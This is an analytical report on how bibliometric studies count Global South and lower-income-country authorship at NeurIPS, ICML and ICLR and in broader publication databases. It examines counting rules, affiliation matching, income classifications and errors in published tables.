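# Bibliometric evidence on Global South authorship in machine learning and AI safety research

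## What is counted, and how a paper is assigned to a country

Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, their authors and their citations. Several groups have used it to find out who publishes artificial intelligence (AI) research and in which countries those people work. This matters to the bodies that summarise AI risk for governments, such as the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They work largely from published evidence, and many of the people they might ask to write or check a summary have published some of it. If hardly any of those people work in Africa or South Asia, these bodies have few African and South Asian reviewers to choose from.

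Counts of Global South authorship depend a good deal on the method. Researchers have to choose the papers, find out where the authors work, match those workplaces to countries, split the credit for joint papers and group the countries. They have no common standard for most of these steps, and Kenya can receive full credit or none for the same paper under different but reasonable rules.

### The conferences and the Global South

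Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from data, publish much of their best-known work at annual conferences, while most other scientists use journals. The three large general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit complete papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept a minority. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, about one in four, according to the business news site KrASIA.

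*Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains how MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, traces the careers of AI researchers. It describes review at NeurIPS as mostly double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, though the most senior chairs can see who wrote each paper. MacroPolo also notes that authors do not have to attend NeurIPS for their paper to be accepted, so a refused visa does not by itself remove anyone from a count.

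"Global South" is a looser term. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, trace it to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in 1969 when criticizing the Vietnam War. It became more common in the 1980s, when the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by income per person, and it later came to suggest the Group of 77, the coalition of developing countries at the United Nations. The traditional definition includes Africa; Latin America and the Caribbean; the Middle East and Asia, except Israel, Japan and South Korea; and Oceania, except Australia and New Zealand. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, defines "developing economies" in essentially the same way in *Country classification*, the list it uses for its statistics.

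Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners and found that they disagreed on what "Global South" means. Some meant particular regions, some meant low- and middle-income countries, and some meant places with a colonial past. A common complaint was that the term lumps together countries with very different political power and technical capacity. Some theorists use "South" for marginalised people wherever they live, which a paper's affiliation line doesn't show. Counting requires choosing a list of countries.

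### From a list of papers to a list of countries

Most studies count every paper accepted at a conference in a given year. But NeurIPS (2026) announced that this year's conference will feature 88 papers already accepted by journals, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and a study could reasonably include or exclude these. Other studies rank papers by citations. MacroPolo decided against this, partly because survey articles attract outsized numbers of citations and partly because groups of authors can inflate each other's totals. It also observed that citation-based studies tend to give China a substantially larger share.

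Another method is to count only a sample of papers, which is risky for small countries. Tracing careers by hand takes time, so MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random from NeurIPS 2022, with 867 authors between them. A sample of that size gives a usable estimate for the United States or China, but almost none for Africa. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), a study of the societal impact statements in NeurIPS 2020 papers, found three papers with an African affiliation among roughly 1,900. A random draw of 186 of those papers would miss all three about three times in four.

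The next step is to find where each author works. Authors normally list one or more institutions, called affiliations, beneath the title. For *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2026), Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues collected affiliations for all three main conferences from the conference websites and from OpenReview, the platform where authors submit papers and reviewers discuss them. For *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Lenders and Oloo needed affiliations for 1,570 papers from computer science and law. They took them from the Scopus database when a paper had a DOI, a permanent digital identifier, and looked up the rest by hand.

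These sources can disagree. An author who has changed jobs, for example, may have one institution on the paper and another in an online profile. AI World, a tracker with links to a European think tank, used authors' OpenReview registrations for NeurIPS 2025 and then switched to direct affiliations for ICLR 2026, which its team considers more robust. The switch may well be an improvement, but any difference between the two counts mixes a change in the research with a change in the source.

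The next step is to assign each institution a country, which is simple for the University of Nairobi but not for Google. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that geocoding software, which looks up the location of a named place, can return the wrong location for organisations with offices around the world, so they wrote fixed rules for some institutions and checked other entries by hand. MacroPolo recorded two countries for every author, that of the workplace and that of the employer's headquarters. A researcher at Tencent's American office therefore counts under the United States by workplace and under China by headquarters. For an American company's laboratory in Bengaluru or Nairobi, the same choice determines whether India or Kenya is credited at all.

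Bakhtiarifard and colleagues recorded affiliations they could not match to a country as unknown and excluded them from their percentages. At NeurIPS 2025 the unknowns made up about a fifth of all papers by weight. Excluding them does not distort the percentages if they resemble the remaining papers. But if matching fails more often for small universities that few databases list, the percentages will understate the countries where such universities are common.

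### Dividing the credit

When a paper has authors in more than one country, researchers must decide how to divide credit between the countries. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 methods for dividing credit. In an earlier study of 99 bibliometric papers, Gauffriau concluded that the choice of method could affect the results in two thirds of them. Many researchers do not justify their choice, and some do not describe it clearly.

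For counts by country, three rules matter most. Take a paper with n authors, and let sᵢ(c) be the share of author i's affiliations that lie in country c. An author with a single workplace in Kenya has a share of 1 for Kenya and 0 for everywhere else; an author with one post in Kenya and one in the United States has ½ for each. The credit that country c receives for the paper is then:

- under full counting, 1 if sᵢ(c) is above zero for at least one author, and otherwise 0;
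- under fractional counting by author, (s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + sₙ(c)) / n;
- under first-author counting, s₁(c).

A country's total is the sum of its credits over all the papers.

*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) describes four variants of fractional counting, which divide credit for a paper equally among its authors, addresses, institutions or countries. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues divide credit by institution, so if a paper lists k different affiliations, each receives 1/k.

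In an invented example, a paper's first author works at a university in India, the next three work in the United States (two at the same university and one at a company), and the fifth works at a university in Kenya. The paper has five authors, four institutions or three countries, depending on which is counted.

| Rule | India | Kenya | United States | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
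| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Depending on the counting method, India's credit ranges from a fifth of a paper to a whole paper, and Kenya's from zero to a whole paper. If the authors listed an American first, India's first-author credit would also drop to zero, although the same people had done the same work.

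If the Kenyan author also holds a post at a second American university and lists both affiliations, fractional counting by author halves Kenya's credit to 0.10. Under the institution rule, the paper now has five institutions, so Kenya's and India's credit each fall from 0.25 to 0.20, although nothing about the Indian author has changed. MacroPolo avoids splitting authors this way by using the affiliation that matches the email address on the paper, so Kenya gets either 0.20 or nothing, depending on which address the author used.

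Under full counting, a paper with authors in India and Kenya counts once for each country, so adding the two countries' counts gives two. Counting papers with at least one author from either country gives one. The continental figures in *AI Ethics Statements* follow the at-least-one rule within each continent, but they overlap between continents: 1,279 papers have a North American affiliation, 557 a European one, 551 an Asian one, 58 one from Oceania, 10 a South American one and 3 an African one. That makes 2,458 entries for about 1,900 papers, so the percentages add up to more than 100. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that critics often object to full counting because the countries' totals add up to more than the world total.

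Waltman and van Eck accept that full counting measures participation, the number of papers in which a country had some part, while fractional counting measures contribution. They favour fractional counting for most comparisons, especially between scientific fields. A standard objection is that equal shares are arbitrary, because co-authors rarely do equal work. They answer that the errors cancel out over a large body of papers, since a country gets too much credit for some and too little for others. This seems right for the United States or India, but it is less convincing for a country with three papers a year, which are too few to average over. It is weaker still if that country's researchers usually have the same role in the team, such as the local partner who collected the data.

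Waltman and van Eck also prefer dividing a paper's credit by author or address to dividing it by institution or country. In their example, a paper has nine authors at one institution and one at another. Division by institution gives each institution half the credit, while division by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1, which is probably closer to their shares of the work. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues divide by institution, which gives a lone partner on a big team more credit than division by author would. If lower-income countries often appear in that role, counting by author would make their already small totals even smaller.

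How much a country's total falls under fractional counting depends on how much its researchers collaborate abroad. Waltman and van Eck compared 25 countries on publications from 2009 and 2010 across all the sciences. When they switched from full counting to fractional counting by address, India's total fell by 11% (from 82,539 to 73,117), China's by 12%, Brazil's by 14%, that of the United States by 16% and Switzerland's by 42%. The switch therefore raises India's standing relative to most of Western Europe. It would presumably lower the standing of any country, rich or poor, whose researchers publish mainly with foreign partners, but the 25 countries include none from sub-Saharan Africa. Choosing between fractional counting by author, address or institution changed totals by less than 1.5% for all 25. Waltman and van Eck caution that results become more sensitive as more countries are included,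 which matters here because the countries at issue are small.

### Workplace, nationality and first degree

An affiliation gives the country of an institution, so a Nigerian professor at a Canadian university counts for Canada. Because papers do not state nationality, people who compile talent trackers use the country where each author took a first degree instead. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call this "a rough proxy for country of origin". It misclassifies anyone who went abroad for a first degree, so a Nepali graduate of an Indian university is counted as Indian.

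Assigning authors to countries by first degree gives very different shares from assigning them by workplace. Sheehan and Zhuang used an earlier edition of the MacroPolo tracker, which covered 675 authors from a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 papers. China's share was 29% by first degree and 11% by workplace, while the United States' share was 20% by first degree and 59% by workplace. In the tracker's NeurIPS 2022 sample, nearly half of the authors had a first degree from China, and 28% worked at Chinese institutions.

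Sheehan and Zhuang do not give India's overall share, but they report that 11% of authors at American institutions in 2019 had taken their first degree in India. These authors made up between 6% and 7% of the whole sample, and a count by affiliation assigns them all to the United States. A count by first degree will give a higher figure than a count by workplace for any country that more researchers leave than enter. By 2025, nine of the ten undergraduate institutions with the most NeurIPS authors were Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, so a ranking by first degree now shows even less of the rest of the Global South than of the United States.

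### Grouping the countries

The World Bank sorts economies into four classes by gross national income per person. Its list for the 2026 fiscal year classed economies as low-income at $1,135 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,495, upper-middle-income up to $13,935, and high-income above that. "Lower-income countries" here means the low and lower-middle classes together, which include India, Kenya and Nigeria but not China, Brazil or South Africa.

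Neither income class nor UNCTAD's development status can stand in for the other.

| Country | World Bank class, fiscal 2026 | Developing economy under UNCTAD's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Low | Yes |
| India, Kenya | Lower-middle | Yes |
| China, Brazil | Upper-middle | Yes |
| Chile, United Arab Emirates, Singapore | High | Yes |
| Ukraine, Serbia | Upper-middle | No |

Chile and the United Arab Emirates are high-income countries within the usual definition of the Global South, so a paper from Abu Dhabi adds to both the Global South and high-income totals. Ukraine and Serbia are middle-income countries outside the Global South. The table of developing economies in the United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) also includes Singapore and Hong Kong, which are richer than much of Europe.

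Countries also change income class. The World Bank revises its list every July, and its *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains the latest changes. Viet Nam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo moved from low to lower-middle. Jordan moved mainly because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy almost 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo moved because a census found fewer people. From this summer, anyone who counts papers using the current list will therefore find fewer in the lower-income group, even if Vietnamese and Jordanian researchers publish exactly as before. The threshold for upper-middle income also changes and is now $4,636, according to Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status*.

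Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give each country the income class it held in the year of the paper. This works for a single year but can make trends misleading. In their figures for NeurIPS, lower-middle-income credit falls from 10.8 papers in 2009 to 3.8 in 2010, while upper-middle-income credit rises from 0.4 to 9.4. The most likely explanation is that China moved from the lower-middle to the upper-middle class based on its 2010 income. A reader who did not know this might mistake the change for a sharp fall in research from poorer countries.

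In the same paper, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues use "LMIC" in two senses. In the main text it means low- and middle-income countries, as is common in development and health research, but in the table of counts it heads the column for lower-middle-income countries alone. For NeurIPS 2025, the broad sense covers about 1,290 papers' worth of credit and the narrow sense covers 41. Anyone quoting an LMIC share from a study needs to check which sense applies, and in particular whether it includes China.

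Regional groupings involve similar decisions that are easy to miss. The World Bank puts Pakistan and Afghanistan with the Middle East and North Africa, so a South Asian total based on its regions omits both. MacroPolo's "Asia" includes Russia. An "Asian" share of any conference includes Japan and South Korea, which the usual lists of the Global South exclude.

China's share also depends on whether Hong Kong is included. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported an analysis of more than 5,000 papers at ICLR 2026, in which mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and Hong Kong for another 7.7%. Some social media users added the two and claimed that China had produced more than half of all the papers at the conference, but the sum is a share of the top 50 institutions' total, not of the whole conference. Such a ranking is also no use for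 finding countries that contribute through many small universities.

China is so large that a Global South total changes substantially depending on whether it is included. Estimates of China's own share also depend on the method. MacroPolo found that 28% of authors at NeurIPS 2022 were at Chinese institutions. For the same conference, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues attributed 17% of the papers they could place to all upper-middle-income countries combined, including China. MacroPolo counted authors rather than fractions of papers, included Hong Kong in China, and used a sample of 186 papers with a 7% margin of error. Each of these differences could explain part of the gap, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

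## Authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR by country and income

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues credit papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to country income groups for each year, in an appendix to a position paper on the environmental and social costs of AI. Of the 5,286 papers they list for NeurIPS 2025, they credit 2,950.9 to high-income countries, 1,248.6 to upper-middle-income countries, 41.4 to lower-middle-income countries and 2.5 to low-income countries. The remaining 1,042.6 have unresolved affiliations.

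Lower-income countries account for 43.9 of the 4,243.4 papers' worth of credit that has a country attached, or 1.0%. Adding upper-middle-income countries, which include China, raises the share to 30.5%. The lower-income share is much the same for the other years and conferences in the table below. The income-group percentages exclude unresolved papers, and the last column gives the unresolved share of all papers.

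| Conference | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-income | Lower-income credit, in papers | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | 93.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% | 6.9 | 0.5% |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 90.0% | 8.8% | 1.2% | 22.4 | 5.4% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 69.5% | 29.4% | 1.0% | 43.9 | 19.7% |
| ICML 2017 | 94.7% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 4.6 | 0.9% |
| ICML 2025 | 73.3% | 25.4% | 1.3% | 41.4 | 3.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 68.3% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 45.0 | 12.4% |

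Authorship credit for researchers in lower-income countries grew 6.4-fold at NeurIPS between 2017 and 2025, but total credit with a known country grew 6.3-fold, so their share hardly changed. Almost all of their credit goes to lower-middle-income countries. Low-income countries, which include Uganda and Rwanda, received 0.06% of the credit with a known country at NeurIPS 2025 and credit for a fifth of one paper at ICLR 2026.

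### Unresolved papers and errors in the table

A fifth of NeurIPS 2025 is missing from these percentages, which is about 24 times the credit of all lower-income countries together. How much this could matter is easy to work out. Let r be the lower-income share among resolved papers, u the unresolved fraction of all papers, and k the number of times more common lower-income institutions are among unresolved papers than among resolved ones. The share across all papers is then

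r × (1 + (k − 1) × u).

For NeurIPS 2025, r is 1.03% and u is 0.197.

| k | Lower-income share of unresolved papers | Lower-income share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 20.7% | 4.9% |

A k above 1 is plausible if, as suggested above, matching fails more often for small universities, but a k of 20 is implausible. It would mean that lower-income countries supply one in five unresolved papers and only one in a hundred of the rest. ICML 2025 is a rough check because it took place in the same year and only 3.5% of its papers are unresolved. Its lower-income share is 1.3%. If the true share at NeurIPS were also 1.3%, k would be about 2.4.

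The unresolved papers matter more for the richer groups. The high-income share at NeurIPS 2025 would be 75.5% if every unresolved paper came from a high-income country and 55.8% if none did. Even the higher figure is about 18 points below the 2017 share, so the share fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

The NeurIPS data also seem to have become less complete. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report a number of "entries" for each year, apparently one for each institution on each paper. NeurIPS had 3.1 entries per paper in 2022, 2.1 in 2023 and 2.0 in 2025, while ICML had 2.8 in 2025. Missing affiliations are a likelier explanation than NeurIPS authors suddenly listing fewer institutions, since many of them also publish at ICML. Lower-income credit at NeurIPS fell from 40.6 papers in 2022 to 19.5 in 2023, as entries per paper fell and the unresolved share rose from 4% to 12%. Missing data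 may therefore account for some of that drop.

Most of the paper totals are sound. The table has 4,035 papers for NeurIPS 2024, the same as the number of accepted papers in Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview*, a page on a website that compiles conference statistics. The table has 5,352 papers for ICLR 2026, and ICLR (2026) reports accepting 5,355.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' ICLR totals for 2022 and 2023 are far too high. They list 2,619 papers for 2022, but ICLR accepted 1,095 (ICLR, 2022). For 2023 they list 3,804, but Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* lists 1,575 accepted papers. According to the same summary, ICLR rejected 1,582 papers in 2022 and 2,285 in 2023, not counting withdrawn ones. Accepted and rejected papers add up to 2,677 and 3,860, within 60 of the table's totals. The table almost certainly includes rejected papers for those two years only.

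The table's ICLR counts and income shares for 2022 and 2023 include both accepted and rejected papers. As a result, the ICLR total rises sharply and then falls by 40% in 2024, although the number of accepted papers rose every year. The lower-income share fell from 1.0% in 2023 to 0.6% in 2024, when the table returns to accepted papers. Reviewers may have rejected papers from lower-income countries more often than others, but the 2024 share is based on credit equivalent to only 12 papers, so chance could explain the difference.

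The other oddity, the jump from the lower-middle to the upper-middle column at NeurIPS between 2009 and 2010, looks like the result of China's change of income class, explained above. Total credit for countries outside the high-income group rose only from 11.7 to 13.2 papers, so the same countries seem to have published at about the same rate. The lower-income figures before 2010 therefore consist largely of Chinese papers and cannot serve as a baseline. From 2010 onwards the lower-income group excludes China, and the group's share of resolved NeurIPS credit stays between 0.4% and 1.4% every year. It was 1.3% in 2010, slightly higher than in 2025.

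### Whether the distribution has become more skewed

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues conclude that low- and middle-income countries are under-represented and that the distribution "has only gotten more skewed in recent years". Their table supports the first claim but not the second, at least in the ordinary sense of "skewed". Between 2017 and 2025, the high-income share of NeurIPS authorship credit fell from 94% to 70%, while the share of low- and middle-income countries rose from 6% to 30%. Concentration across the four income groups, commonly measured as the chance that two randomly drawn units of credit belong to the same group, fell from 0.88 to 0.57.

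Lower-income countries' share of the NeurIPS credit that went to countries outside the high-income group fell from 16% in 2017 to 3.4% in 2025. Upper-middle-income countries have moved further ahead of the poorer countries while catching up with the high-income ones. The gap in raw totals between the high-income and lower-income groups also widened, from 626 papers to 2,907, but this follows from the growth of the conference.

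The income table groups China with other upper-middle-income countries, such as Brazil, South Africa, Türkiye and Malaysia, but a count of first authors separates them. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, published in March 2026, reported that in 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe. It listed 2,152 first authors in China and 1,810 in the United States. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which reprinted the top ten, specifies that the country is where the first author works and credits Paper Copilot for the data.

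The country figures add up to 5,763, about 470 more than the 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted, so the count must either include papers from outside that total or count some first authors twice. Two of the 5,763 have no country listed. Of the rest, China has 37.4% and the United States 31.4%.

Only 19 first authors work in upper-middle-income countries other than China: six in Iran, four in Türkiye, three each in Brazil and Colombia, and one each in Armenia, Malaysia and South Africa. China has 99% of the group's first authors. If its share of fractional credit is similar, China accounts for essentially all of the rise in the upper-middle column. Even if China held all of the upper-middle credit in 2017 but only 95% of it in 2025, it would still account for about 23 of the 24 percentage points by which the group's share rose.

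Talent trackers also show China's share rising. The share of NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions was 11% in the 2019 sample and 28% in the 2022 sample, and The Economist now puts it at around 37%. Over the same years, the upper-middle-income share in the income table rose from 8% to 17% to 29%. In each year, the tracker figure for China alone is higher than the table's figure for the whole upper-middle-income group, which includes China, so the two cannot both be right under the same counting method.

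Hong Kong is probably part of the reason. The World Bank treats it as a separate high-income economy, but the first-author list has no row for it. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 439 author entries for the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone, compared with 455 for Australia, the country in eighth place. Hong Kong has several other large universities and would almost certainly be among the top eight if Paper Copilot counted it separately, so its authors are presumably included in the Chinese total. The unresolved papers may explain more of the difference. Neither changes China's dominance of the upper-middle group. Even if a fifth of the 2,152 first authors worked in Hong Kong, mainland China would still have 99% of it.

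Excluding China, the split of authorship credit by country income at NeurIPS was much the same in 2025 as in 2017. High-income countries held about 98% of the remaining credit in 2025, lower-income countries about 1.5%, and the other upper-middle-income countries less than 0.5%. These figures are estimates because they apply China's share of first authors to fractional credit. Under the more cautious assumption that China holds 95% of upper-middle-income credit, the high-income share of the remainder is 96.5%.

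The Economist doubts that NeurIPS represents the field perfectly. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and Chinese companies tend to release their models openly, while many leading American researchers work at firms that publish little. Conference counts may therefore overstate China's standing relative to the United States. Whether they also understate work in Africa or South Asia depends on where researchers there publish.

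### Authors outside China

The first-author list shows who is in the small remainder. The table defines the Global South as UNCTAD's developing economies, and its percentages are of the 5,761 first authors whose country is known.

| Region | First authors at NeurIPS 2025 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | | 2,152 | 37.4% |
| Southeast Asia | Singapore 157, Vietnam 8, Malaysia 1 | 166 | 2.9% |
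| Middle East and Caucasus | United Arab Emirates 28, Saudi Arabia 10, Iran 6, Türkiye 4, Armenia 1 | 49 | 0.9% |
| South Asia | India 28, Pakistan 1 | 29 | 0.5% |
| Latin America | Brazil 3, Chile 3, Colombia 3 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Africa | Kenya 1, South Africa 1 | 2 | 0.03% |

On this definition, the Global South has 41.8% of first authors at the largest machine learning conference if China is included and 4.4% if it is not. Singapore accounts for most of the 4.4%. Excluding Singapore as well lowers the share to 1.7%, and also excluding the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia lowers it to 1.0%, or 60 people. Readers therefore need the list of included countries to interpret the share.

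Nigeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Mexico and Argentina have no first authors on the list. With numbers this small, one doctoral student can double a country's total, so neither the order of Kenya, Pakistan and Malaysia nor a change from one year to the next is good evidence of a real difference. The regional pattern is more reliable, because Africa has two first authors and would still have only four if that number doubled.

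Lower-income countries have a somewhat smaller share of first authors than of fractional credit. India, Vietnam, Pakistan and Kenya together have 38 first authors, or 0.7%, compared with 1.0% of fractional credit. No low-income country has a first author, although the low-income group has 2.5 papers' worth of credit in the income table. Researchers in these countries may more often join projects led by someone elsewhere. But the two counts also use different methods to locate institutions, and a few geocoding mistakes could account for the 2.5 papers.

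India accounts for 28 of the 38 lower-income first authors and Vietnam for 8. The World Bank moved Vietnam into the upper-middle-income group this summer, so the same list would now show 30 lower-income first authors, or 0.5%. The United Arab Emirates also has 28 first authors, with a tiny fraction of India's population.

Much of the Emirati total probably comes from one institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in Abu Dhabi in 2019. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the affiliations on all accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers for the AI World tracker. Outside China and the United States, it picks out this university, two in Singapore and one in South Korea. A wealthy state can evidently build a presence at these conferences within a few years, but this is little evidence of what Kenya or Bangladesh could afford.

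*The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, is more optimistic about the spread of research. It compares the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025, finds that China is now the largest and fastest-growing contributor, and adds that the rest of the world is rapidly narrowing the gap. The hubs it names are Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Japan, all high-income economies. This evidence shows research spreading among rich places, but not whether it is spreading to lower-income countries.

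Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview* lists 5,637 author entries from American institutions and 2,406 from Chinese ones. By NeurIPS 2025, Paper Copilot had China ahead by 12,046 to 9,058. This comparison is only a rough guide to the change, because the conferences differ and the ICLR figures appear to include rejected papers. Both lists have the same top eight countries: China, the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Germany, Singapore, Canada and Australia.

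China again led at ICLR 2026, with about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). That is a plurality, although the title suggests a majority. Among the 4% of papers chosen for oral presentation, the Chinese share was about 30% and the American share about 40%, the reverse of the split among posters. In the top-50 ranking of institutions described earlier, the United States had about 32% and mainland China 44%, according to the South China Morning Post. Neither source breaks down the countries with the smallest shares.

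Sallan (2026), in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, mapped every country he found in 504 papers from the Scopus database. He gave each country one credit per paper, which produced 780 pairs of paper and country. The United States came first and China second. Because the map was largely empty, he concluded that Africa and South America "are excluded from the current AI race". That conclusion goes further than his data, which cover about one in seven of the conference's 3,703 papers. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues find that lower-income countries earned credit equal to 33.9 papers across the full conference. If that credit were spread evenly, Sallan's 504 papers would include fewer than five papers' worth, most of it probably from India. His sample could easily miss a country that took part in three or four papers.

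Hosting a conference does little for a country's authorship in the short run. ICLR met in Kigali in 2023, but the income table for that year shows a credit of 0.0 for low-income countries, including Rwanda, even though it includes rejected papers. When ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro this year, Brazil had the sixth-largest delegation, with 377 of the 9,954 participants (ICLR, 2026, fact sheet). The nearest comparable figure for authorship is Brazil's three first authors at NeurIPS a few months earlier. Attendance may lead to papers later, but participant counts should not be used to measure authorship.

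### Earlier rankings and diversity indexes

Researchers began measuring the geography of these conferences several years before China overtook the United States. Freire, Porcaro and Gómez (2020), in *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, proposed a set of indexes for gender, geography and the balance between universities and companies. They borrowed the geographical one from ecology, where the Shannon index describes how many species live in a habitat and how evenly they are spread. If pᵢ is the share of people who work in country i, the index is

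H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is zero when everyone works in one country, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of countries, when all countries have equal shares. Freire and colleagues calculated H separately for authors, keynote speakers and organisers, took the plain average, and divided it by 3.5 to bring the result roughly between 0 and 1. They calculated the author value from a random 10% of the papers.

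NeurIPS scored 0.36 in both 2017 and 2018, 0.19 in 2019 and 0.50 in 2020, and ICML ranged from 0.30 to 0.41 over the same years. The 2019 NeurIPS score is suspicious and may be based on data copied from the wrong row. Freire and colleagues record only five author countries for that year, from a sample of 549 people, and the numbers of countries among authors, speakers and organisers are identical to those for RecSys 2019, a much smaller conference on recommender systems.

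Even with clean data, the index would be of little use for measuring Global South authorship. Keynote speakers carry a third of the weight, so inviting one from a new country can change the score more than adding a hundred papers. The score also doesn't depend on which countries are represented, so a conference divided equally among ten rich countries would score 0.66, higher than any conference in the study.

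Freire and colleagues checked their samples against the United Nations list of least developed countries, which then had 46 members, because a count of countries could hide the absence of poor ones. They found nobody from any of the 46. That list is narrower than the lower-income group and leaves out India, Kenya and Nigeria. A 10% sample was also unlikely to include anyone from the listed countries, since low-income countries received only 2.2 papers' worth of credit in the full NeurIPS count for 2017 to 2020.

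The best-known ranking from this period is by Gleb Chuvpilo, managing partner of the investment firm Thundermark Capital. ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019) describes an early edition, which covered about 2,200 papers from NeurIPS and ICML and gave each institution a "publication index". The scores are fractional (Google had 167.3 and Stanford 82.3), so the index evidently divides credit for joint papers. Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, reported that none of the top ten countries in the 2020 edition were in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia, and that Vietnam, the highest-placed country from these regions, was 27th. No university or company from Africa or Latin America appeared in the two top-100 lists.

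Singapore is in Southeast Asia and ranks among the leading countries in every later count, so Chan and colleagues presumably left it out of the region, perhaps because it is so rich. Vietnam shares 26th place with Greece on The Economist's list of first authors for 2025. The measures are different, but Vietnam's position seems to have hardly changed despite five years of rapid growth in the field.

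Vietnam's presence has also depended heavily on one company. VinAI, a private laboratory, says it published 88 papers at leading AI conferences in its first three years and that Thundermark's 2022 ranking placed it among the global top 20. It was the only Vietnamese company on that list. By comparison, Vietnamese institutions together had eight first authors at NeurIPS in 2025.

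## How the picture changes in broader databases, and what they leave out

The main conferences publish a small part of AI research. NeurIPS accepted 4,035 papers in 2024, while Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for that year, or 64 times as many. All conferences together supplied about 24% of the 258,000. The report gives the journals' share as 62.8%, but the 124,000 journal articles on its chart come to only 48%. Most of the remainder are preprints, which authors post online without peer review.

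Researchers count all these papers using bibliographic databases such as OpenAlex, Dimensions, Scopus and Web of Science. India's share of papers is far larger in these databases than at the conferences, while sub-Saharan Africa's share is still very small.

### Counts of all AI papers

In *Research on artificial intelligence*, Draux used Dimensions, a database run by the company Digital Science, to count papers from 2012 to 2023. Her definition of AI is broad and includes bioinformatics and computational chemistry. India's output rose from under 4,000 papers a year to more than 17,000 in 2023, when it exceeded the United Kingdom's. Draux does not explain how she credits joint papers. Her totals are also hard to reconcile, because she credits American institutions with 772,000 papers, an average of about 64,000 a year, but ranks the United States behind China in 2023, when China published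 just under 60,000.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, counts English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024. India is third with 186,797 articles, 10% of the total, and its annual output more than tripled over the period. ETO uses full counting, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes the center's data. No African or Latin American country is in ETO's top ten, and neither is Iran, so each has fewer articles than tenth-placed France, which has 40,424, or about 2%.

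*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex data from the OECD, with fractional counting by author. India's share of AI publications rose from 1.1% in 2000 to 8.2% in 2015 and 9.8% in 2025, though the last figure is provisional because the database did not yet include all of that year's papers. China's share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015 and then doubled, which looks more like a change in OpenAlex's coverage than a collapse in Chinese research. The countries Hung lists account for 81.5% of the 2025 total. All other countries, including Iran, Brazil and the whole of Africa, share the remaining 18.5%.

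Stanford HAI also uses OpenAlex, but it includes only publications in English and uses full counting. In 2024 India had 7.6% of the credits and China 17.8%, while 39.3% had no known country. Excluding those credits, India's share is 12.4% and China's 29.2%.

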